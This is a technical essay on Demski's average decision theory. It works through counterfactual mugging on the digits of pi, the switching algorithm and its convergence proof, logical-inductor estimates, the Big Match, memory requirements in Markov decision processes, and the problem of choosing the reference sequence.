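An AsDT agent that can compute the digit refuses to pay when the digit is even, because it expects −100 from paying and 0 from refusing. It therefore also fails Omega's test on odd digits, so it earns nothing on any problem. As a commenter on Demski's post pointed out, the sequence also violates the conditions of the original AsDT guarantee, because "always pay" takes the same action every time but its expected payoff varies.

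The limit of 4,950 is an assumption. Émile Borel conjectured in 1909 that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of pi's decimals in the long run, but according to *Digits of pi* (2025) nobody has proved it. The 314 trillion digits examined in *Can π generate itself?* (2026) are consistent with the conjecture, but no finite number of digits can establish a limit. *On the Continued Fraction Expansion of Almost All Real Numbers* (2024) notes that nobody even knows whether each digit occurs infinitely often. At least two digits must, because pi is irrational, but irrationality alone does not rule out that the only digits that do are even.

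"Always pay" has a positive average payoff whenever more than one digit in 101 is odd, so the case for paying doesn't require the share of odd digits to converge. If that share fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, paying would beat refusing by at least 3,940 dollars per problem on average. However, Demski's theorem would not cover that case, because it requires the limits to exist.

### The algorithm

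Demski represents a decision problem as a computation that takes no input and returns a rational number, the payoff. For a strategy B, avgₙ(B) is the average payoff LC gives supposing the agent outputs what B outputs on every problem in the sequence. He assumes the agent can compute this number.

The designer fixes a finite list of strategies and a margin ε above zero. On problem n, the agent does the following:

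1. It computes which strategy it selected on problem n − 1. Call this strategy P.
2. It computes avgₙ₋₁(B) for every strategy B on the list.
3. If some strategy Q has avgₙ₋₁(Q) > avgₙ₋₁(P) + ε, it switches to Q. Otherwise it keeps P.
4. It outputs what the selected strategy outputs on problem n.

The agent can use any strategy for the first problem. It needs no memory, because it can recompute all its earlier selections. This fits Demski's view that n does not represent time. In his view, each problem is a separate decision, and the agent uses the average only to do well on individual problems.

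Suppose the list contains "always pay" and "always refuse", ε is one dollar, and the agent starts by refusing. The first decimal of pi is odd, so after one problem "always pay" has an average payoff of 10,000 dollars. The agent switches to it on problem 2 and loses 100 dollars, because the second decimal is 4. It would return to refusing only if the average payoff of "always pay" fell below −1 dollar, which would require fewer than one digit in a hundred to be odd.

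The agent uses averages up to problem n − 1 because the nth average normally depends on its own output on problem n, which it may be unable to compute while choosing. In counterfactual mugging, this also means that the strategy it selects on problem n does not depend on the nth digit. When Omega tests the agent by editing that digit in its program, the edited agent selects the same strategy as the real one. The agent therefore receives the 10,000 dollars on odd digits once it has settled on "always pay".

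### Tail-dependence

The agent may follow a bad strategy for a while before it finds a good one, so its average can catch up only if early mistakes eventually stop mattering. This holds if the problems are independent, meaning that the agent's output on one problem never affects the payoff on another. Demski's theorem needs only the weaker condition that the sequence of problems is tail-dependent. This means that if two strategies differ on only finitely many problems and one has a limit of average payoff, the other has the same limit.

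Independent sequences are tail-dependent. If B and C differ on only finitely many problems, their payoffs also differ on only finitely many. If the total difference is D, their average payoffs over n problems differ by at most D/n, which tends to zero.

Tail-dependence also allows links between problems. The payoff on problem n may depend on the outputs on both n and n − 1, as long as the effect goes no further. An early mistake may even lower every later payoff if its effect fades quickly enough. If it lowers the payoff on each later problem n by 1/n, the total loss grows only like the logarithm of n, so the average loss tends to zero. If it lowers every later payoff by the same amount, the sequence is not tail-dependent. Demski thinks of links between problems as interactions between separate versions of the agent, each facing its own problem.

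### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the sequence is tail-dependent and that avgₙ(B) has a limit, L(B), for every strategy B on the finite list. Demski's theorem states that the average payoff of the AvDT agent A then also has a limit, and that

lim avgₙ(A) ≥ L(B) − ε for every B on the list.

The proof starts from the fact that, for each of the finitely many strategies, there is a point after which its average stays within ε/2 of its limit. Let N be the latest of these points. Demski infers that the agent never switches again after N, but this does not follow. Let ε be 1, and suppose that after N strategy P has a steady average of 0, while the average of Q moves between 0.7 and 1.1 as it approaches a limit of 0.9. An agent that follows P will keep it while Q's average is 0.7, but will switch when Q's average reaches 1.1.

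The theorem survives because there can be only finitely many such switches. Suppose the agent switches from P to Q at some point after N. Q's average is then more than ε above P's, and both averages are within ε/2 of their limits. Therefore, at the moment of the switch,

L(Q) > avg(Q) − ε/2 > avg(P) + ε/2 > L(P).

So every switch after N leads to a strategy with a strictly higher limit, and the agent can never return to a strategy it has left. With k strategies on the list, the agent can switch at most k − 1 times after N.

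Let S be the strategy the agent follows after its last switch. From then on the agent outputs what S outputs, so the two differ on only finitely many problems. Tail-dependence then implies that avgₙ(A) converges to L(S). Since the agent never leaves S, the switching rule implies that avgₙ(B) ≤ avgₙ(S) + ε for every B on the list and every later n. Taking limits gives L(B) ≤ L(S) + ε, which is the inequality in the theorem.

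The agent ends up below the best limit only if some inferior strategy has a limit within ε of the best one. In counterfactual mugging with ε = 1, the limits are 4,950 and 0 if the parities are equally frequent, so the agent ends up with "always pay" and gets 4,950.

### Why the margin must be above zero

An agent with ε = 0 can do very badly by switching forever between two strategies whose average payoffs have the same limit. Suppose it must choose left or right on every problem. Left pays 1 on problems 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and right pays 1 on problems 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on. On each problem, the other choice pays 0. "Always left" and "always right" both average 1/2 in the limit. "Always left" is ahead after problems 1, 5 and 9, "always right" is ahead after problems 3, 7 and 11, and they are tied after every even-numbered problem.

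Suppose the agent chooses left on the first problem and receives 1. It chooses left again on problems 2 and 3, where right yields 1. "Always right" now has the higher average payoff, so the agent chooses right on problems 4 and 5, where left yields 1. It switches back to left on problems 6 and 7, and so on. The agent receives 0 on every problem after the first, so its average payoff tends to 0, while the average payoffs of both its strategies tend to 1/2.

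A margin of 0.1 prevents this. After n problems the leader is at most 1/n ahead, so from the tenth problem on no lead is large enough to make the agent switch. It settles on one strategy and averages 1/2 in the limit.

Demski notes that the order of two strategies can keep changing forever only if their limits are equal, so a designer who knew that a single strategy was best could set ε to zero. The agent would then have to switch to the current leader, because if it could switch to any strategy ahead of its present one, it might alternate forever between two inferior strategies with equal limits. A designer could also let ε shrink as n grows, but for any fixed schedule there are sequences on which the leads shrink more slowly than ε, and the agent never settles on one strategy. Demski doubted that anyone could remove the dependence on ε.

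### Averages that are too slow to compute

The agent may be unable to compute these averages. If problem n uses a digit of pi so remote that the agent cannot compute it, the agent cannot compute avgₙ₋₁ either. Demski therefore replaces the exact average of each strategy B with 𝔼ₙ[avgₙ(B)], a logical inductor's expected value for it on day n. If the true averages have a limit, these estimates converge to the same limit, however slow the averages are to compute.

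The reason is provability induction. Suppose the average payoff of "always pay" tends to 4,950. For each n, take the statement "the average payoff of 'always pay' on problems 1 to n is above 4,900". These statements are quick to write down, and all but finitely many are true. Each true one has a proof, because a long enough calculation would confirm it. The inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n therefore tends to 1, even if the calculation would take a thousand years. The statements that the average is above 5,000 are false from some point on and have refutations, so their probabilities tend to 0. The inductor becomes nearly certain that the average lies between 4,900 and 5,000 without having computed it, and the same argument works for any narrower interval around 4,950.

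To get from probabilities to expected values, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as

𝔼ₙ[X] = (ℙₙ(X > 0) + ℙₙ(X > 1/n) + … + ℙₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)) / n,

where ℙₙ is the inductor's probability on day n. The payoffs have to be rescaled so that −100 becomes 0 and 10,000 becomes 1, which turns the limit of 4,950 into 1/2. About half the thresholds in the sum then lie below 1/2 and have probabilities near 1. The rest lie above it and have probabilities near 0, so the whole expression is close to 1/2.

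This is only a sketch, because the number of thresholds grows every day and provability induction handles one sequence of statements at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues fill this gap with a version of provability induction for the expected values of bounded quantities whose definitions are quick to write down. If such quantities are at least b in every world consistent with the axioms, their expected values on day n are at least b in the limit, and the same holds for upper bounds. Applying this to bounds just below and just above 1/2 shows that the estimates tend to 1/2.

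The proof of Demski's theorem depends only on the limits of the averages in the switching rule. The estimates have the same limits, so the proof works for them too. The agent may take much longer to settle, because the estimates must also become steady.

### What kind of ignorance averaging imitates

An AvDT agent may know the nth digit when it decides whether to pay. The digit makes little difference because it affects only one of the n payoffs in the average. For "always pay", changing the digit from odd to even lowers the average by 10,100/n dollars, which is about a dollar on problem 10,000. AsDT uses only the present payoff, which the same change lowers by the full 10,100 dollars.

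The commenter on Demski's post described averaging as a way of introducing artificial logical uncertainty, and wondered whether it was a form of "un-updating" from a better informed state. Demski thought it wasn't, because un-updating means choosing a specific fact and returning the inductor to its state before it learned that fact, whereas AvDT uses the inductor's latest state. He compared AvDT to "pretending you don't know which problem in the sequence you're at". avgₙ(B) is exactly the expected payoff of B for someone who faces one of the first n problems, each with probability 1/n, without knowing which. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had already suggested treating the position of the digit as random, so that its parity behaves like a coin toss.

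This kind of ignorance does not depend on the digits of pi being hard to compute. Suppose Omega instead asks for money whenever n is even. "Always pay" then receives 10,000, −100, 10,000, −100 and so on, and its average provably tends to 4,950. An AvDT agent ends up paying on every even n, although it is easy to check whether n is even.

*Logical inductors and implicit beliefs* reaches the opposite verdict on this case. Its agent pays when Omega asks about the trillionth digit of pi, but not when Omega asks about the third. The agent defers to its early beliefs, but may first think for an amount of time proportional to the length of the question. That is too little to compute a remote digit of pi but enough to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent keeps its money in this case.

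Whether an agent using policy selection pays also depends on how hard the digit is to compute. In the version from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017), the agent chooses its policy using the inductor's beliefs from an earlier day, f(n), and the policy can then use the later beliefs. The agent pays if the digit was too hard to compute by day f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it knows less when it chooses its policy and takes longer to reach reasonable policies.

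The original argument for paying was that the agent would have accepted the wager before it knew the outcome. It doesn't support AvDT when Omega uses the parity of n, since nobody who had been told that n is 10,000 would have accepted a bet that it is odd. AvDT's case for paying depends instead on which numbers the sequence contains. If it contained only even numbers, "always refuse" would have the higher average payoff.

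### What the theorem assumes

Apart from tail-dependence, the theorem makes three assumptions. The first is that every strategy on the list has a limiting average, including strategies the agent never ends up using. Suppose the list for counterfactual mugging also includes a strategy that alternates between stretches of paying and stretches of refusing, each nine times as long as everything before it. If odd and even digits are equally frequent, the strategy's average payoff swings between about 450 and 4,500 dollars forever. The agent still settles on "always pay", which averages 4,950 dollars, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

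The list must also be finite. Suppose it contains a strategy that always receives 1/2, together with the infinite family of rivals described earlier, the kth of which receives 1 on problems 1 to k and 0 from then on. If the agent always switches to the rival with the smallest k among those whose average is still 1, it picks one that has just received its last 1. It then receives 0 until that rival's average has fallen by more than ε, and the same thing happens at every later switch. In the limit, the agent falls short of the strategy that always receives 1/2 by 1/2, however small ε is. Demski doubted that the restriction to finite lists could be removed.

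The theorem's largest assumption is that the counterfactuals are supplied, because it evaluates strategies by whatever figures LC gives. Suppose LC varied what the agent does but held Omega's prediction fixed. If the agent refuses, Omega has predicted refusal, so LC would show "always pay" losing 100 dollars on even digits and gaining nothing on odd ones, an average of about −50, against 0 for refusing. The agent would keep refusing and satisfy the theorem's inequality by LC's figures, while forgoing 4,950 dollars per problem. Demski supplied no system for producing the right counterfactuals. He also doubted that an agent could learn them by a method like AsDT's optimistic choice of embedders, mainly because he did not think that method worked well for AsDT.

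## Why averages admit complicated and history-dependent strategies

In counterfactual mugging, the best strategy takes the same action every time and only its payoff varies. In a 2017 comment on his post, Demski claimed that his approach also helps when the best strategy's actions vary. He wrote that AsDT can handle only problems in which the best strategy takes the same action each time. Tail-dependence, he said, allows the best strategy to be complicated and even to depend somewhat on earlier outputs, partly because it concerns the limit of average payoffs. His description of AsDT applies to the original version, whose guarantee required every strategy's actions to settle. The 2018 version admits strategies that never settle, but it can still miss the best of them.

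### Resting and harvesting

Suppose that on each problem an agent either rests or harvests. Resting pays 0. Harvesting pays 3 if the agent rested on the previous problem and 1 if it harvested, and a harvest on problem 1 pays 1. Two strategies then have these payoffs:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always harvest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate, starting with a rest | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
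| Average of alternation so far | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Alternation averages 1.5 in the limit, and no strategy does better. Every harvest that pays 3 comes directly after a rest that pays 0, so each such pair averages 1.5, and every other problem pays at most 1.

The lower limit of the raw payoffs is 0 for alternation and 1 for constant harvesting. An agent that ranked strategies by this number would harvest forever and average 0.5 less per problem than alternation. The raw standard instead uses the limit of the difference between payoffs. Both strategies fail it, because alternation's lead over constant harvesting switches between −1 and 2. No agent can meet the raw standard against both rivals. It would need payoffs close to 1 on odd-numbered problems and close to 3 on even-numbered ones, but to get 3 on one problem it must rest on the problem before, which pays 0. Alternation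 meets the average standard against every rival.

The 2018 version of AsDT does badly here even with both strategies on its list. Suppose its embedder runs a strategy on the current problem and the previous one. On even-numbered problems, alternation has an expected payoff of 3 and constant harvesting has 1, so the agent copies alternation and harvests. On odd-numbered problems, alternation has 0 and constant harvesting has 1, so the agent copies constant harvesting and harvests again. It therefore never rests and receives 1 every time. When it copies alternation's harvest, it doesn't get the payoff of 3 because it didn't rest on the previous problem.

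An AvDT agent with ε = 0.1 that starts by harvesting does better. After two problems, alternation averages 1.5 and harvesting averages 1, so the agent switches to alternation on problem 3. Alternation's average never falls below 1 again, so the agent never switches back. Its payoffs are 1, 1, 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, with an average that tends to 1.5.

Demski's theorem covers this case because the sequence is tail-dependent. An output affects only the payoffs on its own problem and the next, so two strategies that give the same outputs after problem N receive the same payoffs from problem N + 2 on.

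The original AsDT had one way to improve on constant harvesting, because it allowed a strategy to output a probability distribution over actions. A strategy that harvests with probability p on every problem, independently each time, has an expected payoff from problem 2 on of

p · (3(1 − p) + p) = 3p − 2p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 1.125. The distribution over actions and the expected payoff stay constant, so the strategy meets the original convergence conditions. Its expected payoff is 0.125 higher than that of constant harvesting, but 0.375 lower than that of alternation.

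### Payoffs that settle although actions do not

Some complicated strategies meet the raw standard without averages. Suppose the agent receives 1 if its output differs from its last output, and 0 otherwise. An agent that alternates between two actions receives 1 on every problem after the first, so its raw payoffs converge and it meets the raw standard. The original AsDT excluded this strategy only because its actions don't converge, and renaming the actions "switch" and "stay" makes them converge, as in bit prediction.

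Renaming doesn't help with the harvest, because the payoffs themselves alternate between 0 and 3. The designer could instead merge the problems in pairs, so that alternation yields 3 per pair and constant harvesting yields 2. Both strategies' raw payoffs then converge, and alternation ranks higher under the raw standard. But if the best cycle took three problems, the pair totals would still vary, so the designer has to know the cycle's length beforehand. The average converges for a cycle of any length, so the designer only needs to put the right strategy on the list.

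### How a function of n can depend on the past

AvDT's strategies take only the number n as input, so they have no record of earlier problems. A strategy can still work out its own earlier outputs by running itself on smaller numbers. For example, the rule "rest if you harvested last time, and otherwise harvest" rests on problem 1, harvests on problem 2, and so on, if it counts problem 0 as a harvest, so its output depends only on n. Since Demski's decision problems are computations, a strategy can also recompute what its earlier outputs earned, although this may take too long to be practical.

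A strategy recomputes its own past in this way, and that past may differ from the agent's. In the harvest example, the AvDT agent harvested on problems 1 and 2, whereas the strategy it adopts on problem 3 would have rested on problem 1 and harvested on problem 2. The difference does no harm there, but if the agent had switched on an even-numbered problem, it would have harvested after a harvest and once received 1 instead of 3. Tail-dependence guarantees that such mismatches do not change the limit.

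Demski's proof would fail if strategies could depend on the agent's actual record. One such strategy is to rest on problem 1, then alternate if the agent's first output was a rest and always rest otherwise. An agent that follows this strategy from the start averages 1.5, but one that harvests on problem 1 and adopts the strategy later will rest forever and average 0. The proof requires the agent and the strategy to give the same outputs after the last switch, which they do if the strategy depends only on n.

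Strategies that depend only on n, the number of the problem, are much weaker when the payoffs depend on coin tosses or on an opponent whose moves the agent cannot predict, because they can't reconstruct those events from n. Game theorists have a standard example of how much payoff an agent can lose as a result.

### The Big Match

The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is a game of infinitely many stages. On each stage player 2 chooses L or R, and player 1, without seeing that choice, chooses B or T. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) gives these payoffs to player 1, where an asterisk means that player 1 receives the same payoff on every later stage, whatever either player does:

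| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1* | 0* |
| B | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 wants its average payoff to be high, and player 2 wants it to be low. If player 2 tosses a fair coin at every stage, player 1 has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever strategy it uses, so it cannot guarantee more than that.

Without memory, player 1 cannot guarantee anything above 0. If it never plays T, player 2 can play L forever. If it plays T with the same positive probability at every stage, player 2 can play R until T comes up, which will eventually happen, and player 1 then receives 0 forever.

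Knowing the stage number doesn't help player 1. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the stage number, so here it is a list of probabilities for playing T on stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Player 2 can play R until the chance that player 1 has yet to play its first T but eventually will is below 1 in 100, and then play L forever. Player 1 then averages 0 in the limit unless it plays its first T after the switch, so its expected average is below 0.01. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) likewise reports that no Markov strategy in the Big Match is near-optimal for long-run average payoffs.

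Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that player 1 can come as close to 1/2 as it likes by counting player 2's past moves. Let m be the number of times player 2 has played R minus the number of times it has played L, and fix a positive whole number M. Player 1 plays T with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

If player 2 has mostly played R, then B has given player 1 high payoffs, and player 1 rarely risks playing T. The probability of T rises as player 2 plays L more often, and it reaches 1 when the number of L's exceeds the number of R's by M.

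To see why this works, write k for m + M and give the game a provisional value of 1/2 for as long as player 1 has not played T. The value becomes 1 if player 1 plays T against L, and 0 if it plays T against R. Then the expected value after any further number of stages is at least k/(2(k + 1)). This is true for zero further stages, because 1/2 is larger. Suppose it is true for some number of further stages, and add one more stage at the beginning, with k at least 1. If player 2 plays L on it, k falls by 1 and the expected value is at least

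1/(k + 1)² + (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · (k − 1)/(2k) = k/(2(k + 1)).

If player 2 plays R, k rises by 1 and the expected value is at least

(1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · (k + 1)/(2(k + 2)) = k/(2(k + 1)).

When k is 0, the bound is 0 and holds trivially. The game starts with k = M, so player 1 secures M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9 and 0.495 for M = 99. The provisional value of 1/2 is not too high, because as long as player 1 keeps playing B, L never leads R by more than M, and so the lower limit of player 1's average payoff is at least 1/2.

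History matters because the same strategy has to do well over every long horizon. If payoffs are instead discounted, so that stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), Player 1 can secure exactly 1/2 without memory by playing T with probability λ/(1 + λ) on every stage. This probability tends to 0 as λ does, and a player who never plays T can secure only a payoff of 0. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives a modified Big Match in which a strategy with two memory states is optimal for every small enough λ, but no Markov strategy is close to optimal for all of them.

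Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy needs a count whose range grows as the game goes on. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, earlier near-optimal strategies used a number of memory states that grows linearly with the number of stages. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký reduced this for the Big Match to a power of the logarithm of the number of stages. A player therefore needs to remember little of the history, but the stage number alone is not enough.

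The result also depends on where the averaging begins. Suppose M is 9 and player 2 plays R a million times and then L a million times. Player 1 has about a 9 in 10 chance of not playing T in the first million stages. If it doesn't, it is very unlikely to play T during the next half million, because m is still large. As long as it doesn't play T, it receives 0 on each of those half million stages, but its average from stage 1 stays above 0.6. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) considers all ways of averaging that give the same result when the whole sequence of payoffs is shifted by one stage. These include averages over longer and longer stretches that begin later and later. No strategy of player 1 guarantees a positive payoff under all of them at once.

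In the Big Match, a single T determines the payoff on every later stage, so the game is not tail-dependent and Demski's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose player 2 always plays L, and an AvDT agent has two strategies on its list, "always B" and "T on stage 1, then B". If the agent starts with the first, it receives 0, sees that the second would have averaged 1, and switches. But the second strategy plays B from stage 2 on, so the agent never plays T and receives 0 forever.

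### How much memory each limit requires

The Big Match needs memory because an opponent can exploit a player who has none, but averages can require memory even without an opponent. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, studied Markov decision processes, in which a single agent moves between states. The agent chooses some moves, the others are random, and each move carries a reward. Under the point payoff objective, the agent tries to maximize the probability that the lower limit of the rewards is at least 0. The mean payoff objective replaces the rewards with their running average.

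With finitely many states, both objectives have optimal strategies that use no memory and no randomness. The harvest example has two states, "just rested" and "just harvested". The rule "harvest if you have just rested, rest if you have just harvested" depends only on the current state, and it produces alternation. Whether a strategy counts as history-dependent therefore depends partly on what the state description includes.

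With infinitely many states, the two objectives come apart. Mayr and Munday distinguish two simple kinds of memory. A step counter records how many moves the agent has made, and a reward counter records the sum of its rewards so far. Near-optimal strategies need the following memory:

| Process | Raw rewards | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | None | None |
| Infinitely many states, finitely many moves from each | None | Step counter and reward counter |
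| Infinitely many states, infinitely many moves from some | Step counter | Step counter and reward counter |

To show that the two counters suffice for averages, Mayr and Munday build a second process, whose states also contain the number of moves and the total reward so far. They replace the reward for each move with the average reward up to that move. The mean payoff in the original process then equals the point payoff in the new one, where a memoryless strategy is nearly optimal for that payoff. Since the new states contain the two counters, an agent that keeps both can use the same strategy in the original process.

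To show that the agent needs both a step counter and a reward counter, Mayr and Munday join infinitely many gadgets in a row. In each gadget, one of several branches with different rewards is picked at random, and then the agent has to pick the matching branch. If it doesn't, it either lowers its average or runs a higher risk of falling into a trap, where every later reward is −1. The number of branches grows from gadget to gadget, so no finite memory can keep track of which one was picked. An agent with both counters can work out the branch from its total reward. One version defeats agents that have only a step counter and any finite amount of extra memory, and another defeats agents that have only a reward counter and finite extra memory, even if they randomize.

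An AvDT strategy always has n as a step counter. It also has a reward counter if it can recompute its earlier payoffs, which it can't do if they depended on chance events that it can't recompute. So restricting strategies to functions of n loses nothing in principle when every payoff follows from a computation, but can lose a great deal otherwise.

These lower bounds don't contradict Demski's theorem, which only compares the agent with the strategies on its list and requires tail-dependence. A trap violates tail-dependence in the same way as T in the Big Match, because a single early action can change all the payoffs that follow, even though no finite number of early payoffs affects the limiting average. By contrast, *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* reports that near-optimal strategies without memory exist in irreducible stochastic games, where play can always return to any state.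 The harvest example resembles those games, since the agent can always rest again. So averages do admit the kind of dependence on history that Demski described, but the examples that require the most memory are outside the scope of his theorem.

### Giving up one problem's payoff for another's

Alternation makes sense if n stands for time and a single farmer collects all the payoffs, because the farmer gives up 1 today and gains 2 tomorrow. But for Demski n does not stand for time, and a link between two problems is an interaction between separate versions of the agent. The version that faces problem 1 then receives 0 instead of 1, so that the version that faces problem 2 can receive 3 instead of 1. The same happens in every later pair of problems, so each odd-numbered version loses 1 without compensation while each even-numbered version gains 2.

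Demski wrote that AvDT adds up payoffs only in order to get high payoffs on individual problems, but on half of these problems it gets a lower payoff than constant harvesting would. The obvious objection is that an agent should care only about the problem it faces. Whatever the previous version did, harvesting yields at least 1 and resting yields 0, so an odd-numbered version that understands its situation has no reason to rest. Asking it to rest because its number is odd is no more persuasive than asking an agent in counterfactual mugging to pay when it can calculate the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* describes the similar tension in that case, where the agent might as well be paying "because 2+2=4".

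Resting on problem 1 in the harvest example raises the payoff on problem 2, so if the other versions of the agent exist, one of them gains 2 for the 1 that the first version loses. The sacrifice in counterfactual mugging on successive digits of pi is different, because paying on an even digit benefits no version of the agent.

The first version still has no reason to accept a lower payoff unless it cares about the others. If it does, for instance because all the versions want money for the same cause, then uₙ does not describe what each of them wants. A version that values the total would already prefer to rest on its own problem, so resting would not be a sacrifice. The average standard then corrects for a badly chosen payoff function.

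Another defence appeals to what the agent would have chosen before it learned its number. If it might be facing any of the first n problems, for some large even n, alternation has an expected payoff of 1.5 and constant harvesting has 1. But the agent has to know whether its number is odd in order to alternate, so it must choose the strategy as if it did not know its number and then use the number to carry the strategy out. Someone who rejects updatelessness will see no reason for an agent that can use its number to choose as if it did not know it.

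*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside cases, where an updateless policy benefits the agent in the situation it is in, from mixed-upside cases, where the policy makes the agent worse off in that situation and benefits other possible selves. The discussion suggests that we want the all-upside kind and that the mixed-upside kind fails under logical uncertainty, though it also supports paying in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Alternation is mixed-upside, since the odd-numbered versions only lose. Harvesting with probability 3/4 is closer to all-upside. Before the random draw, every version from the second on expects 1.125 instead of 1, and none of them is singled out to lose. Only the further rise from 1.125 to 1.5 requires some versions to give up their payoffs for others.

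An agent can also pay in counterfactual mugging without accepting such transfers. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls policy selection a better approach to the problems that average decision theory was meant to solve. Policy selection relies on the inductor's early beliefs, but only those about the payoff on the current problem. The early beliefs already include whether n is odd, so on an odd-numbered problem the agent expects 0 from alternation and at least 1 from harvesting. It would not rest on problem 1 to raise its payoff on problem 2.

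## Which sequence a decision belongs to

AvDT judges a strategy by its average payoff over a sequence of problems, and the same problem can belong to many sequences. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski calls this a big limitation of his own theory, because different sequences can lead to different answers to the same problem.

His example is counterfactual mugging on the digits of pi. On some late problem the digit is even, so Omega asks for 100 dollars. If that problem belongs to the sequence of all digits, "always pay" averages 4,950 dollars in the limit, provided odd and even digits are equally frequent, and the agent pays. The problem also belongs to the sequence of problems on which Omega asks for money, which are numbers 2, 6, 7, 11, 16 and so on. There "always pay" loses 100 dollars every time, while "always refuse" averages 0, so the agent refuses. Both sequences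 meet the conditions of Demski's theorem, so the theorem supports both paying and refusing on the same problem.

Demski sees two ways to interpret shortening the sequence. It could mean that Omega makes its offer only when it will make money, and nobody should pay an Omega like that. On the other view, the agent faces exactly the same situation as before, and only the list of other problems has changed. Nothing in AvDT requires the list to match what Omega does, so a designer could leave out the odd digits even though Omega keeps paying out on them.

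No agent can do well on both sequences unless its margin ε is large. Suppose an agent would pay on a share q of the problems, and that q is the same for even and odd digits, as it should be if its choice does not depend on the digit. The agent earns 4,950(1 − q) dollars less than "always pay" on the full sequence, and 100q dollars less than "always refuse" on the even digits. Both shortfalls are within ε only if ε is at least about 98 dollars.

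The raw standard doesn't have this problem, because an agent that meets it on a sequence also meets it on every infinite subsequence. In counterfactual mugging, though, neither paying nor refusing meets it on the full sequence, since each does worse than the other infinitely often.

It can be impossible for an agent to be optimal on many sequences at once even if none of them is a subsequence of another, though Demski thought this condition might be enough. Adding one unrelated problem to the sequence of even digits means it is no longer a subsequence of the full one, but the conflict remains because one problem cannot change a limiting average. For finitely many sequences of independent problems with bounded payoffs, it is enough that the problems any two sequences share have density zero in both. The agent can then run AvDT separately on each sequence, and its choices on the shared problems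 don't affect any of the limiting averages.

### The sequence as a prior

Demski compares the sequence to the prior in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff according to the probabilities it started with. AvDT's sequence likewise determines "what spread of possibilities to prepare for". The correspondence is exact in counterfactual mugging. If a fraction q of the digits in the sequence are even, the average payoff of "always pay" equals its expected payoff for someone who assigns probability q to the digit being even.

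A designer can set q to any value by leaving out digits. Suppose odd and even digits are equally frequent in pi and the designer keeps all the even ones. Paying then gains about 98 dollars on average if the list also includes every 50th odd digit, but loses about 50 dollars on average if it includes only every 200th.

The agent acts on the frequencies in the list, which fits Demski's description of not knowing one's position. If averaging instead made the agent un-learn the digit, the agent would think odd and even equally likely, whatever else was on the list. Under Demski's description, leaving the odd digits out of the list has the same effect as learning that the digit is even. An agent that might be facing any of the first n problems, and then learns that Omega is asking for money, has only the even digits left to consider. A designer who chooses a sequence therefore also chooses which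 facts the agent will disregard.

A similar difficulty in the philosophy of probability is called the reference class problem. If the probability of an event is its frequency in a class of similar events, the probability depends on which class is used. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers and to the class of runners, and their death rates differ. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for prediction, because a narrower class uses more of what the predictor knows. Here, an agent following this advice would place a digit it knows to be even in the class of even digits, and would refuse to pay.

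Demski's rule of thumb is the opposite, to pick the broader sequence unless there is information against it. He admits that his unease about needing an arbitrary sequence may come from habit, since he is used to agents that need an arbitrary prior. But he doesn't expect anyone to find a good universal sequence. A list of every possible problem would still leave open how often each kind occurs, and the order of the list affects the averages. A broad sequence can also give the problem at hand too little weight. Suppose one problem in 10,000 is a counterfactual mugging and the agent's strategies agree on all the others. Paying then raises the overall average by only about 50 cents, so an agent with ε = 1 dollar that starts by refusing will refuse forever.

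### Letting Omega fix the sequence

The choice would be less arbitrary if it depended on how Omega picks its questions. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* considered an Omega that offers 100 dollars if the second prime number is 4, provided that the agent would pay 1 dollar if it isn't, and thought that the agent should try to model how Omega came to ask about this fact. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, the agent should refuse to pay, even if it can't tell that they are false.

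Demski first objected that this would commit the agent to bad deals. It might give up 10 dollars for the sake of a million in a world it considers extremely unlikely, just because Omega had thought that world likely. He later allowed that an agent might pay even when Omega asks about "P and not P", if Omega chose the statement by a fair process that was equally likely to pick a true one, because paying would then be part of a policy with a high average payoff.

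On this proposal, the right sequence is the one that Omega's procedure would generate, and someone who leaves out the odd digits has made a factual mistake about Omega. But the agent then needs beliefs about that procedure, and must decide which of its knowledge to set aside when forming them. The commenter wondered whether the agent should go back past Omega's starting conditions to those of the universe.

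### Estimating the payoff before the digit is known

The case for paying doesn't require an average over problems. Suppose that on some early day m, a logical inductor gives even odds to the parity of the nth digit. The expected raw payoff of "always pay" on problem n alone is then

𝔼ₘ[uₙ(always pay)] = 10,000/2 − 100/2 = 4,950,

against 0 for refusing. AsDT refuses because it consults the inductor too late, but an agent could also consider a single problem and still pay.

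Removing other problems from the list doesn't change the early estimate, as long as the problem statement gives the digit's position in pi. If the statement instead refers to "the 500,000th even digit of pi", the inductor can immediately infer that the digit is even.

Withholding the axioms of arithmetic would not make the agent ignorant of the digit. According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, a powerful universal inductor's probabilities reflect the digits of pi even if it is uncertain which axioms apply. The endless string of pi's digits has a very short description, shorter than that of a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it, so the inductor assigns more probability to the pattern continuing. It stays uncertain about a late digit only if it has done too little computation.

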